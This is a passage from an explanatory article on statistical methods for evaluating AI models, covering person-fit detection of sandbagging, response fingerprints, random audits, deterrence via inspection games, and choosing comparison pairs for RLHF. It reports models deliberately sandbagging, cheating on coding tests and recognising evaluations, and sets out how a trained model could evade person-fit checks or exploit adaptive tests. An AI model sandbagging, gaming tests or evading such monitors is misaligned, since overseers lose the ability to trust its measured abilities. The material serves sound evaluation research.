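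The corrected random sample held up because it doesn't depend entirely on its predictions. It predicts the new model's result on every question, then corrects the predicted average using the gap between predictions and actual results on the random sample. If the predictions are useless, the estimate is roughly the plain average. This makes the method a safe choice, but the gain is small. With stronger models, it reduced the error by 13% at 50 questions and 2% at 200.

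### Repairs and what they miss

Priors are the easiest fix and mainly protect against extreme estimates from small calibration groups. They don't correct for extra traits, related questions or shifted difficulties. A prior can also make a bad model look better by removing the implausible estimates that might have alerted someone.

Testers can catch more problems with fit checks, such as repeating the split-half check, looking for leftover correlations between questions, comparing one-trait and multi-trait models, and testing whether items behave differently across groups. However, these checks cover only the examinees the tester already has. Dhar and colleagues found strong split-half agreement within each language, yet the same discrimination estimates changed greatly between languages. A split-half check would also miss a quirk shared by every calibration model, because both halves would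 have it.

Recalibration helps when items change over time. She and Lin recommend it after any major change to an agent's model, prompts or tools, and after lasting shifts in its results on individual questions. It can require few runs if the test uses only difficulty. With 200 questions, difficulty groups based on a single day's 14 runs had an error of 1.41 points, almost the same as with all 287 runs. She and Lin suggest this was because the agent changed little during the study. Recalibration always comes late for a much stronger model, because someone first has to run that model on many of the questions.

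The most general repair is a random reserve, a set of questions that the tester picks at random instead of by the selection rule. If the agent's pass rate on these questions differs clearly from the statistical model's prediction, the model fits poorly, and the tester can fall back on the random results. This check works even if the tester doesn't know why the model fits poorly. Occasional full runs, which She and Lin also recommend, serve the same purpose.

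But a small reserve detects only large errors. With 50 random questions and a pass rate near one half, the standard error is about 7 points, so even regression's 13.6-point average error on stronger models would go undetected about half the time. Detecting a 5-point error equally often takes about 400 questions. A team that grades 50 answers per run and reserves ten for random questions would need 40 runs to collect that many, and the error would have to stay the same throughout.

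A random reserve can also miss errors that cancel out. If the model overestimates an agent at lookups and underestimates it at analysis, the overall prediction may still be right. Rare failures are even harder to find. A failure that occurs once in a hundred questions has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of ten. Because the reserve uses the same benchmark and grader, it also can't reveal the grader's mistakes or an agent that behaves differently because it recognizes the test.

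## Detecting language models that change their behaviour when tested

A random reserve of questions can't expose a model that behaves differently throughout a test, because it will treat those questions like the rest of the test. To detect such sandbagging, a tester has to find something odd in the answers or compare them with the model's behaviour at another time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both and caught most of the models they had instructed to sandbag. But nobody had trained those models to avoid detection, so the results are probably close to a best case.

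### Models with orders to be careful

The experiment used 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a refusal counted as a pass. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, told the model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. In uniform runs, this instruction applied to every request; in targeted runs, only to the model's weakest category of harm; and in triggered runs, only when a certain phrase appeared. The team wrote three versions of each prompt, using a plain instruction, a persona and an incentive.

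These models were trying to look safer than they were. A model hiding a dangerous skill would instead fail tests of that skill on purpose, but the same statistical methods apply.

The tester knew each item's estimated difficulty and discrimination and saw the model's answers, but had no honest run of the same model for comparison. That is enough to calculate a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for an examinee with the estimated θ. The team used one called l_z. It starts with l, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of the answers the examinee gave. It then subtracts the value expected at that θ and divides by the standard deviation:

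l_z = (l − E) / √V

E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)]

V = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

A negative value means that the pattern is less probable than usual. Suppose two models each refuse three of six requests. Under the Rasch model they get the same θ, and so the same chances of refusing each request:

| Chance of refusing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Refuses | Complies |
| 0.8 | Refuses | Refuses |
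| 0.7 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 0.3 | Complies | Complies |
| 0.2 | Complies | Complies |
| 0.1 | Complies | Refuses |
| l | −1.37 | −5.76 |
| l_z | 1.12 | −2.16 |

Here E is −2.87 and √V is 1.34. Model B's pattern is 81 times less probable than Model A's, although their scores are equal. Model B complied with a request that similar models nearly always refuse, and refused one that they nearly always accept. A model that is unusually cautious about one topic would produce a pattern like this.

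### What person-fit caught

The team flagged any run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a cutoff that also flags 10% of 171 models answering normally. If l_z followed a standard bell curve, the 10% cutoff would be −1.28. But l_z tends to vary less than that when θ is estimated from the same answers, so it is safer to take the cutoff from real models.

| Prompt | Targeted runs flagged | Triggered runs flagged | Uniform runs flagged |
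|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 90% | 97% | 35% |

The sample is small, so even if the runs were independent, 28 flags in 31 targeted runs would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75 to 97%. Shortening the test to 100 items made little difference with the plain prompt.

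A 10% false-alarm rate is also high if sandbagging is rare. If 10 models in 1,000 sandbag selectively, the test would flag about nine of them and 99 of the others. Someone would then have to investigate all 108, and only about one in 12 would be sandbagging. In people, odd patterns can also come from guessing, carelessness and fatigue-like lapses in effort, according to *Identifying person misfit using the person backward stepwise reliability curve (PBRC)*. In a language model, special training on one topic or errors by an automatic judge could produce them too.

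### Why uniform caution escapes, and how to catch it

Suppose the instruction to be careful adds the same amount, δ, to a model's refusal strictness on every item. Its chance of refusing becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ + δ − b)))

A model that shifts its trait θ by the same amount δ on every question has the same response curve as an honest model whose trait is θ + δ. A tester who estimates the trait from the answers gets roughly θ + δ and sees nothing odd in the pattern. Person-fit statistics caught more of the uniform runs with the incentive prompt, perhaps because that prompt raised caution unevenly.

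However, a tester who knows how strict the model used to be can usually detect a uniform change. Uniform prompts raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 logits, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for targeted and triggered ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a new estimate from 40 items with the model's earlier one, and flagged the model if the difference exceeded the smallest change that a test of that length can reliably detect. This caught 84% of the runs with uniform prompts. Forty perfectly matched Rasch items give a standard error of about 0.32 logits, so a shift of 1.69 is much easier to distinguish from measurement error than one of 0.3.

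Together, the two tests caught 94 to 97% of runs of each type, but flagging a model when either test is positive will also cause more false alarms. The comparison also needs an honest earlier estimate, which a new model doesn't have. A model that was equally cautious in the earlier and current tests will show no shift. A developer may also have made the model stricter for good reasons, which would produce the same kind of shift.

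### Fingerprints

A company that offers a model over the internet can replace it without changing its name. If the replacement has a similar estimated ability (θ), comparing abilities won't reveal the swap. Such close matches were rare in the study, where a 40-item test could tell apart 99.5% of the 8,911 possible pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The models in each of the other 41 pairs still gave different answers to a median of 1,052 items across all eight benchmarks.

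A response fingerprint identifies a model by its answers to a fixed set of items. The tester records the answers, gives the same items again later and counts how many results have changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested 16 online services on 500 items each and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The other two services appeared to be running the same model under different names, and the method correctly did not distinguish between them.

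Some results normally change when the same service answers the same items again, and how many depends on the judge. The median was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer but 25% on TruthfulQA, whose judge measures text similarity. The team concluded that one service had changed within two months because 33.6% of its TruthfulQA results differed, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling. That may be right, but the 25% median for repeated runs makes the evidence less clear.

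Comparing a model's answers with a stored fingerprint of its earlier ones shows whether it still answers a test as it did before. If the model was already sandbagging when the fingerprint was recorded, even a perfect match doesn't show how it behaves outside the test.

### A model that tries to evade the tests

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that prompted models are probably easier to catch than models trained to vary their behaviour. A trained model could probably get past person-fit by picking a false θ and refusing each request with the probability that the formula gives for that θ. Its answers would look just like those of an honest model at that level, so l_z would flag both equally often. The model would need good estimates of each item's difficulty, and the team has published its own. An ability comparison could still catch this model if an honest earlier estimate exists.

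An adaptive test would probably make evasion easier. The person-fit results came from items spread over a wide range of difficulty, while adaptive tests mostly use items that the examinee has about a 50% chance of passing. At 50%, a pass and a fail are equally likely, so no pattern of answers is more suspicious than any other. Failing an item instead of passing it lowers l by 2.20 if the chance of passing was 0.9, by 0.41 if it was 0.6, and by 0 if it was 0.5. A model that refused three of the six requests above at random would have an average l_z of about −2.2. If all six items had been at its apparent level, its answers would have looked normal.

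Testers can reduce this problem by adding some items that should be very easy or very hard for the examinee. These items reveal little about θ, but they make unusual response patterns easier to detect with person-fit statistics, and a random reserve will usually contain a few. Adaptive testing could itself help if the program followed up on odd answers, for instance by asking more questions about a topic on which a model seems strangely cautious, but nobody seems to have tried this on language models.

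### Failing on purpose to get easier questions

Human examinees can also try to steer an adaptive test. In a strategy the statistician Howard Wainer described in 1993, they answer questions wrongly on purpose so that the test gives them easier ones, then go back and correct all their answers. This works only if the exam lets them change their answers.

Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered an examinee who deliberately fails all 30 questions of an adaptive exam and then goes back to correct the answers. Weaker examinees gained at most 0.2 logits, and one slip on an easy question could erase that gain. Strong examinees always lost. Anyone who left without making the corrections could lose eight logits or more. The strategy fails because item response theory accounts for question difficulty. If someone passes 30 Rasch questions of difficulty −3, the ability estimate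 with the usual prior is only about 0.7, even if their true ability is 2.

Later evidence was less reassuring. In *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999) used simulations and real examinees, and found that the strategy sometimes raised estimates and sometimes lowered them, depending on factors including the scoring method, the examinee's ability and how well they carried out the plan. Most exam boards prevent the strategy. In *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision*, Wang, Fellouris and Chang (2015) reported that no adaptive exam then in operation let examinees revise their answers.

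That rule doesn't stop a model from deliberately scoring low, for example on a test of dangerous skills, because the model doesn't need to go back and correct its answers. In a short test, it may only need to fail the first few questions. The program will then choose easy ones, and passing those raises the ability estimate slowly. One certification exam that allowed revision switched to questions of pass-mark difficulty whenever an examinee's success rate was suspiciously low. The same safeguard would suit a capability test, because a model that failed the early questions would still get hard ones.

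### Why some checks should be random

If a language model can predict which cases a person will check, it can behave well on those and differently on the rest. *Testing under Strategic Manipulation* (Qiu and Shan, 2026) describes similar behaviour by European banks. The banks report their leverage ratio, a measure of financial strength, only once a quarter, and some have temporarily reduced their assets just before the reporting date to improve it.

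Suppose a reviewer can check 10 of 100 categories of task. If the reviewer always picks the 10 that a formula rates most informative, they will never catch a model that misbehaves only in the other 90. If they pick 10 at random and a model misbehaves in 20 categories, they have a 90% chance of checking at least one of those 20. A compromise is to choose five by formula and five at random, which gives each of the other 95 categories about a 5% chance of a check.

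A tester who selects questions at random needn't make them all equally likely. In *Game-Theoretic Question Selection for Tests*, Li and Conitzer (2017) modelled an exam whose questions have leaked to examinees who can memorize only some of the answers. They called a fixed choice of questions "fatally flawed" and calculated the best probabilities for a random choice. Using these probabilities worked modestly better than making all questions equally likely when different examinees found unrelated questions hard, and much better when everyone found the same questions hard. For a pass-or-fail exam with a single question, one of the best strategies is to pick a good subset of questions and give each an equal chance. The tester can therefore use information about the questions without becoming predictable, but needs to know a good deal about the examinees.

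Randomness doesn't help in every kind of test. Qiu and Shan prove that when everyone must pass the same two tests, and can adjust their figures before each, a known order with stricter tests does at least as well as a random order. But nobody in their model can skip a test, whereas the case for random checks is strongest when most of the examinee's work goes unchecked.

### How many checks would deter cheating

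Random checks may also discourage cheating in the first place. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who might break the rules. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. If honesty pays nothing and the inspector catches cheating with probability p, then cheating pays an average of

(1 − p) × gain − p × penalty

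This is negative, and honesty is the better choice, when

p > gain / (gain + penalty)

If the penalty is 19 times the gain from cheating, checking more than 5% of cases is enough to deter it. If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector has to check more than half. Both figures assume that every check finds any cheating. An inspector who misses half of it would need to check more than 10% of cases in the first example.

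False alarms raise the required chance of detection further, because they make honesty less attractive. In the same example, if an honest examinee has a 10% chance of a false alarm and loses ten times the gain from cheating when one occurs, the required chance doubles from 5% to 10%.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) presents a related model in which behaviour depends only on the product of the chance of detection and the penalty. In this model, rare checks with severe penalties can deter as well as frequent checks with mild ones. If this applied to AI models, overseers with few reviewers could make up for infrequent checks by increasing the penalty.

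The formula may not fit a language model, because it isn't clear whether retraining, withdrawal or anything else would be a penalty for a model. The model may also lack information about how often people check, and its training may have produced behaviour that doesn't depend on the chance or size of a penalty. The formula fits the developer better, since a company can lose a contract and knows what the contract is worth.

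Two recent experiments tested whether the prospect of a check changes what a model does. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so that every pass was a cheat. It cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. One added sentence changed that:

| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
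| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

The plain rule worked best even though it didn't mention a check, so the warnings may have worked mainly by hinting at what the user wanted. Ghosh also offered the model a command line that he falsely described as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cases of cheating moved there, which also suggests that fear of detection wasn't the main cause.

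Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, used similar tasks with five models and, in half of each model's episodes, added a warning that a human auditor would review every file change. The warning had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. Two Claude models never cheated, while the other three cheated in 65 to 86% of episodes. In a later trial with seven models, adding one sentence that gave the written specification priority over the tests ended cheating in all 280 episodes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was one of the models that never cheated here, so its behaviour in Ghosh's experiment evidently depended much on the set-up. Clear instructions look like a better first step than warnings of review for saving reviewers' time.

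### Whether models recognize tests

Deterrence also fails if the examinee can tell when nobody is checking. Avenhaus notes that regular fare dodgers in Munich often recognize ticket inspectors before the inspectors reach them. Language models have a similar ability. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

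That study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked to, so it doesn't show that they do so unprompted or act on it. The evidence for either is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, found written reasoning that suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, though, because an obviously dangerous task could both look like a test and make a model more careful.

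In *CheatBench* (2026), agents that said they suspected an honesty test was under way cheated no less than others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another finding that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do. The remarks are also an incomplete guide to whether models recognize a test, since they may do so without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines this problem.

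The doubt alone can make a test unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A more precise estimate of θ wouldn't have helped, but checking a random sample of the model's ordinary work, chosen after the work was done, might have, because the model couldn't have told from a task whether people would check the work.

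## Choosing which pairs of answers people compare

When a developer trains an AI model to give the answers people prefer, the person judging the answers is the examinee. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and say which is better. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

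A developer can generate many more pairs of answers than people can compare. The theory of adaptive testing extends to choosing which pairs to show people, but pairs that improve the reward model don't always improve the language model.

### From exam questions to pairs of answers

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the chance that a person prefers answer i to answer j. If their rewards are r_i and r_j, it is

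P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

This is the Rasch model with r_i in place of the examinee's ability and r_j in place of the question's difficulty. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward leaves them unchanged.

The main practical difference is calibration, because an adaptive exam already has estimates of its questions' difficulties and needs only one number for the examinee. In preference learning, every answer has its own unknown reward, and most answers are new. Developers get round this by describing each answer with features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the text. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features. Estimating the weights becomes a logistic regression on the differences between answers' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey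 of the statistics. The weights apply to every answer, so a choice between two answers about jazz can help to score answers about tax. The drawback is that there are many weights to estimate instead of a single trait, since even the small language model LLaMA 7B supplies 4,096 features.

### Learning about several weights at once

Let x be the list of differences between two answers' features, and p the chance that a person prefers the first answer. One comparison then adds

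p(1 − p)xxᵀ

to the total Fisher information. The term xxᵀ is a matrix, a square table containing the product of every pair of entries in x. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the one for a single trait, multiplied by x². As in an exam, a toss-up is worth more than a foregone conclusion. But the answers also have to differ, since two nearly identical answers are a toss-up that reveals almost nothing.

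To rank pairs, the program has to turn the matrix into one number. D-optimal design uses the determinant, which for a two-by-two matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights.

Suppose answers have two features, detail and warmth, and the program starts with a standard deviation of 2 for each weight. That prior counts as 0.25 units of information about each. The first pair differs by one unit in detail only, so x = (1, 0), and the choice is a toss-up, which adds another 0.25 units about detail. These are the options for a second toss-up:

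| Comparisons so far | Information about detail | Information about warmth | Determinant | Standard errors (detail, warmth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.41, 2.00 |
| Second pair also differs in detail | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 1.15, 2.00 |
| Second pair differs in warmth | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.41, 1.41 |

Repeating a comparison would improve only the better of the two estimates. The pair that differs in warmth gives the higher determinant, so D-optimal design selects it. It would select the repeat only if people had more than about an 85% chance of choosing one particular answer in the warmth comparison.

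Since p depends on the unknown weights, the program has to update its estimate of them and recalculate as choices come in. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) simplifies the calculation by leaving out p(1 − p). Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the simpler matrix to select comparisons in batches, so that several people can work at once. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that this shortcut does not guarantee the best design, because it ignores how predictable each choice is.

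D-optimal design also uses comparisons to measure differences that nobody needs to know precisely. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model mainly needs to identify the better answer. An interval of 1 to 5 for the reward gap between two answers is wide but makes clear which is better, while a much narrower interval of −0.3 to 0.5 leaves that in doubt. Their rule picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink most before it excluded zero.

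In an artificial case with 100 independent comparisons, 99 of them clear and one with a gap of 0.1, a rule based only on interval width needs on the order of 10,000 labels. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### A better reward model or a better language model

These rules all aim to improve the reward model, and Zhao and Jun leave open how its accuracy affects the language model trained with it. An early result suggested that improving the first does not always improve the second. In the original RLHF work of 2017, the program asked people to compare the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, note that this made performance worse on some tasks.

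Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured both outcomes in the same experiment. They collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 30 language models and used nine different rules to select one pair per prompt. An AI judge scored answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. The team then used each set of pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table shows gains over the starting model, in points out of 100, for six of the rules:

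| Rule | Pair it selects | Gain of language model (four benchmarks) | Gain of reward model (one benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that may be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | One answer that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
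| DeltaQwen | A large model's answer and a small model's answer | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The team treats differences below 0.8 points for the language model and 2 points for the reward model as noise. InfoMax, the rule closest to adaptive testing, therefore did no better than random selection for the reward model and clearly worse for the language model. DeltaUCB and DRTS beat random selection for both models. The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these two rules than with 60,000 random ones.

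Melikidze and colleagues argue that pairing a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one gives a cleaner training signal than pairing two good answers. Choosing pairs by Fisher information would instead favor closely matched answers. By that measure, if a person would prefer one answer 95% of the time, their choice carries only about a fifth as much information as a toss-up.

It also weakens the case for asking a person at all, because DeltaQwen produced the best language model in the table without any judgments, by assuming that the large model's answer was better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how to build training data than about how to allocate human attention. More than two thirds of DeltaUCB's advantage over random selection came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, on which an AI judge compares answers. Random selection also did much better with two training methods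 related to DPO than with DPO itself, though only with large datasets.

### When random pairs did as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also found little benefit from using uncertainty to choose comparisons. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new answers as it learns. Their active method selected the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in the model's own implied rewards. The baseline selected pairs at random under the same labelling budget.

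The figures below are for training on harmlessness. They show how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the starting model, averaged over three runs:

| Judge | Selection | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Random | 77.1% | 60.9% | 73.6% |
| Skywork | Active | 72.7% | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Random | 85.5% | 85.1% | 68.5% |
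| GPT-5 mini | Active | 78.5% | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| Beaver | Random | 86.3% | 60.2% | 54.9% |
| Beaver | Active | 87.5% | 60.5% | 75.9% |

Random selection was about as good as active selection with the Skywork judge and better with GPT-5 mini, although active selection preserved general ability slightly better in the GPT-5 mini runs. The clearest exception was Gemma 2B with the Beaver judge. The model lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks with random selection, because some runs collapsed, and lost nothing with active selection. Beaver's win rates need caution, however, because in one collapsed run Gemma ended up giving only empty answers and still had a win rate above 70%.

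Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. The extra three minutes are a serious delay when an AI judge supplies the labels, but they would matter little if people compared the answers. The better reason to choose pairs at random is that active selection gave no consistent gain.

Both this method and DeltaUCB are designed to find large gaps, but their results differ. One likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues could pair answers from 30 models of very different quality, whereas Oh and colleagues took both answers from the same small model.

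### Selecting pairs for the model's behaviour

A more principled approach is to ask which errors in the weights would change the trained model's behaviour. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove that the expected loss from training on n comparisons is roughly proportional to

(1/n) × trace(IΣ⁻¹)

Here Σ measures how well the selected pairs cover each direction, and I measures how much an error in that direction would affect the model. The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

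Suppose errors in one of two independent directions matter four times as much as errors in the other. If a share s of the comparisons goes to the more important direction, the loss is proportional to 4/s + 1/(1 − s). D-optimal design would split the comparisons equally, which makes this expression 10. Giving two thirds to the more important direction minimises it, at 9. The gain is modest here, but it grows when most directions hardly affect behaviour. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) illustrates the problem with a navigation task, where the most uncertain location may be far from any good route.

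Han and colleagues tested their criterion on GPT-2 Large, with 175 labelled pairs of film-review texts, and on Pythia 2.8B, with at least 80,400 pairs from a dataset of human preferences. In both experiments, models trained on the selected pairs were better than models trained on arbitrary pairs. The method also suits human judging because it selects all the pairs before anyone judges them.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in the number of choices needed, in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their system matched the results of ordinary RLHF on 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000. But it also updated the reward model and the language model continually and used an improved training rule, so the reduction can't all be attributed to pair selection. All four 2026 training experiments took their labels from AI judges, simulations or existing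 datasets rather than collecting new choices from people.

### How a preference differs from an exam answer

An exam question has a right answer, so the statistical model can treat a strong student's wrong answer as a slip. But when two people prefer different answers, both may be reporting their preferences correctly. Suppose 60% of people always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. Bradley-Terry would score the short answer 0.41 higher, just as it would if each person chose the short answer 60% of the time. A language model trained to maximize these scores might always be brief, giving 40% of its users the answer they like less.

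Such a split also looks like a near-tie, so an uncertainty rule may keep selecting it. More comparisons would estimate the 60% more precisely, but they wouldn't reveal the two groups unless the developer records who made each choice. Selecting near-ties can also fill the sample with contested subjects, so the pairs no longer represent what people usually ask the system.

Close comparisons are probably harder for people, too. If the answers' features differ by the same amount, the formula makes a toss-up worth 0.25 units and a choice with 80% agreement worth 0.16, so it favours the toss-up per comparison. But if the clearer pair takes three minutes to judge, the toss-up is the better use of time only if it takes less than about 4.7 minutes. A person who can't tell two answers apart may also pick one at random, which adds no information, or choose based on length or tone. A long run of hard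 pairs would presumably tire reviewers faster as well.

### Choosing the annotator as well

Annotators, the people who make the comparisons, also differ in how reliably they choose the better answer. The method in *Dual Active Learning* picks the person and the pair together. Liu, Shi and Sun give each annotator a consistency β for each subject, so that someone can be reliable on law and erratic on music. The chance of preferring the first answer becomes

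P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × reward gap))

and the comparison adds β²p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the information. β plays the same role as an exam question's discrimination. Before each query, the program calculates the determinant for every combination of pair and annotator, and it selects the highest.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most consistent annotator isn't always the most informative. These are the values of β²p(1 − p) for a close pair and a clear one:

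| Annotator's consistency (β) | Reward gap of 0.5 | Reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.02 |

The most consistent annotator is by far the best choice for the close pair. On the clear pair, that person would almost certainly pick the better answer, which the program already predicts. The annotator with β = 1 occasionally picks the worse answer, and the program can estimate the size of the gap from how often that happens.

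Liu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers to compare answers to legal questions. The mathematics supports this only if non-lawyers' mistakes are random and follow the formula. If a confident tone regularly misleads non-lawyers, their choices will bias the reward model, and the program will count that bias as information.

In theory, with enough comparisons, choosing both pairs and annotators gives at least as high a determinant as choosing only the pairs or only the annotators. Liu and colleagues also report that their method estimated rewards better than existing methods in tests on several datasets, including PRISM, which records who made each choice. Like D-optimal design generally, the method is designed to improve the reward estimate, but they also tested whether the resulting reward model picks better answers from a set.

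The main theory treats each person's β as known, but in practice a developer has to estimate it from earlier choices, which can exclude a minority. Suppose 80 of 100 annotators always prefer gentle criticism and 20 always prefer blunt criticism. The model has one reward for everyone, which will favour gentle criticism, so the 20 will seem to choose the worse answer every time. Since β can't be negative, the best estimate for them is zero, and the formula then assigns their answers zero information. The program would stop asking them, and the answers it collected from then on would all favour gentle criticism.

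A developer can avoid this by setting each group's share of the comparisons in advance and choosing annotators at random within each group. The program can still select the pairs. This approach is somewhat less statistically efficient, and someone still has to decide which groups to include and how much weight to give each.

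## Choosing which AI outputs people check to estimate an error rate

The safeguard for minority annotators, which sets each group's share of a sample in advance and draws at random within the groups, is an old survey sampling technique. Statisticians use it to estimate an average for a whole population, and it works just as well for estimating what share of an AI system's outputs are bad. It requires a known audit probability for every output, which is the chance that the output goes to a person, but it doesn't require a latent trait, item difficulties or a panel of earlier examinees.

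An automatic judge can usually score every output, and its scores can improve an error-rate estimate based on a limited number of human labels. The scores can guide which outputs people check, and they can also be used to correct the estimate afterwards. Recent experiments suggest that sorting the outputs by score before sampling is enough to get most of the benefit.

### Two groups and 100 labels

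Suppose an AI system produced 1,000 outputs last month, and the judge scored 900 as safe and 100 as doubtful. Nobody knows yet that 2% of the outputs scored safe and 40% of those scored doubtful are bad, which makes 58 bad outputs, or 5.8%. People have time to label 100 of the 1,000 outputs.

If they label a simple random sample, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√(0.058 × 0.942 / 100) = 2.3 percentage points

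Part of this error comes from the mix of outputs in the sample. A random sample should contain about ten doubtful outputs, but it can easily contain seven or 13, and then the estimate will be too low or too high. Stratified sampling fixes the mix. The organisation splits the outputs into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. It then weights each group's result by the group's share of all outputs:

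estimate = 0.9 × (bad share of labelled safe outputs) + 0.1 × (bad share of labelled doubtful outputs)

With labels in proportion to the groups' sizes, 90 and 10, the standard error falls to

√(0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 90 + 0.1² × 0.4 × 0.6 / 10) = 2.0 points

The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to do better. Each group should get labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the human labels within it. For the safe outputs this is 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126, and for the doubtful ones 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049. The best split is therefore 72 and 28:

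| Method | Safe outputs labelled | Doubtful outputs labelled | Standard error (points) | Simple random labels needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 90 | About 10 | 2.3 | 100 |
| Proportional strata | 90 | 10 | 2.0 | 131 |
| Neyman's split | 72 | 28 | 1.75 | 178 |

At five minutes a label, Neyman's split saves six and a half hours compared with a simple random sample of the same precision. (These figures treat the 1,000 outputs as part of a much larger stream. If the organisation only cares about this batch, all three standard errors are slightly smaller.)

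Neyman's rule, like Fisher information, favours cases whose outcome is hard to predict, but it also accounts for how many outputs each label represents. It assigns 72 of the 100 labels to outputs that are almost certainly fine because there are nine times as many of them, so a small error in their estimated failure rate has a large effect on the overall estimate.

### Why every output needs some chance of being checked

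If people used all 100 labels on the 100 doubtful outputs, they would find 40 bad outputs, more than under any other plan. That is a good result if the aim is to stop individual failures. But they would miss 18 of the 58 bad outputs and couldn't tell this from the data. The organisation could then incorrectly report a failure rate of 40%, based on the outputs checked, or 4%, based on all outputs.

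Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago, when they evaluated screening tests by following up mainly the patients the tests had flagged. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) credit Begg and Greenes with showing in 1983 that the analysis must account for this selective follow-up to avoid verification bias.

If every output has some chance of a check, weights can undo the selection. Under Neyman's split, a safe output has an audit probability of 72/900 = 0.08 and a doubtful one 28/100 = 0.28. Inverse-probability weighting counts each labelled output as one divided by its audit probability, so a labelled safe output stands for 12.5 outputs and a doubtful one for about 3.6. Suppose people find one bad output among the 72 and 11 among the 28. The raw failure rate in the sample is 12%, but the weighted estimate is

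(1 × 12.5 + 11 × 3.57) / 1,000 = 5.2%

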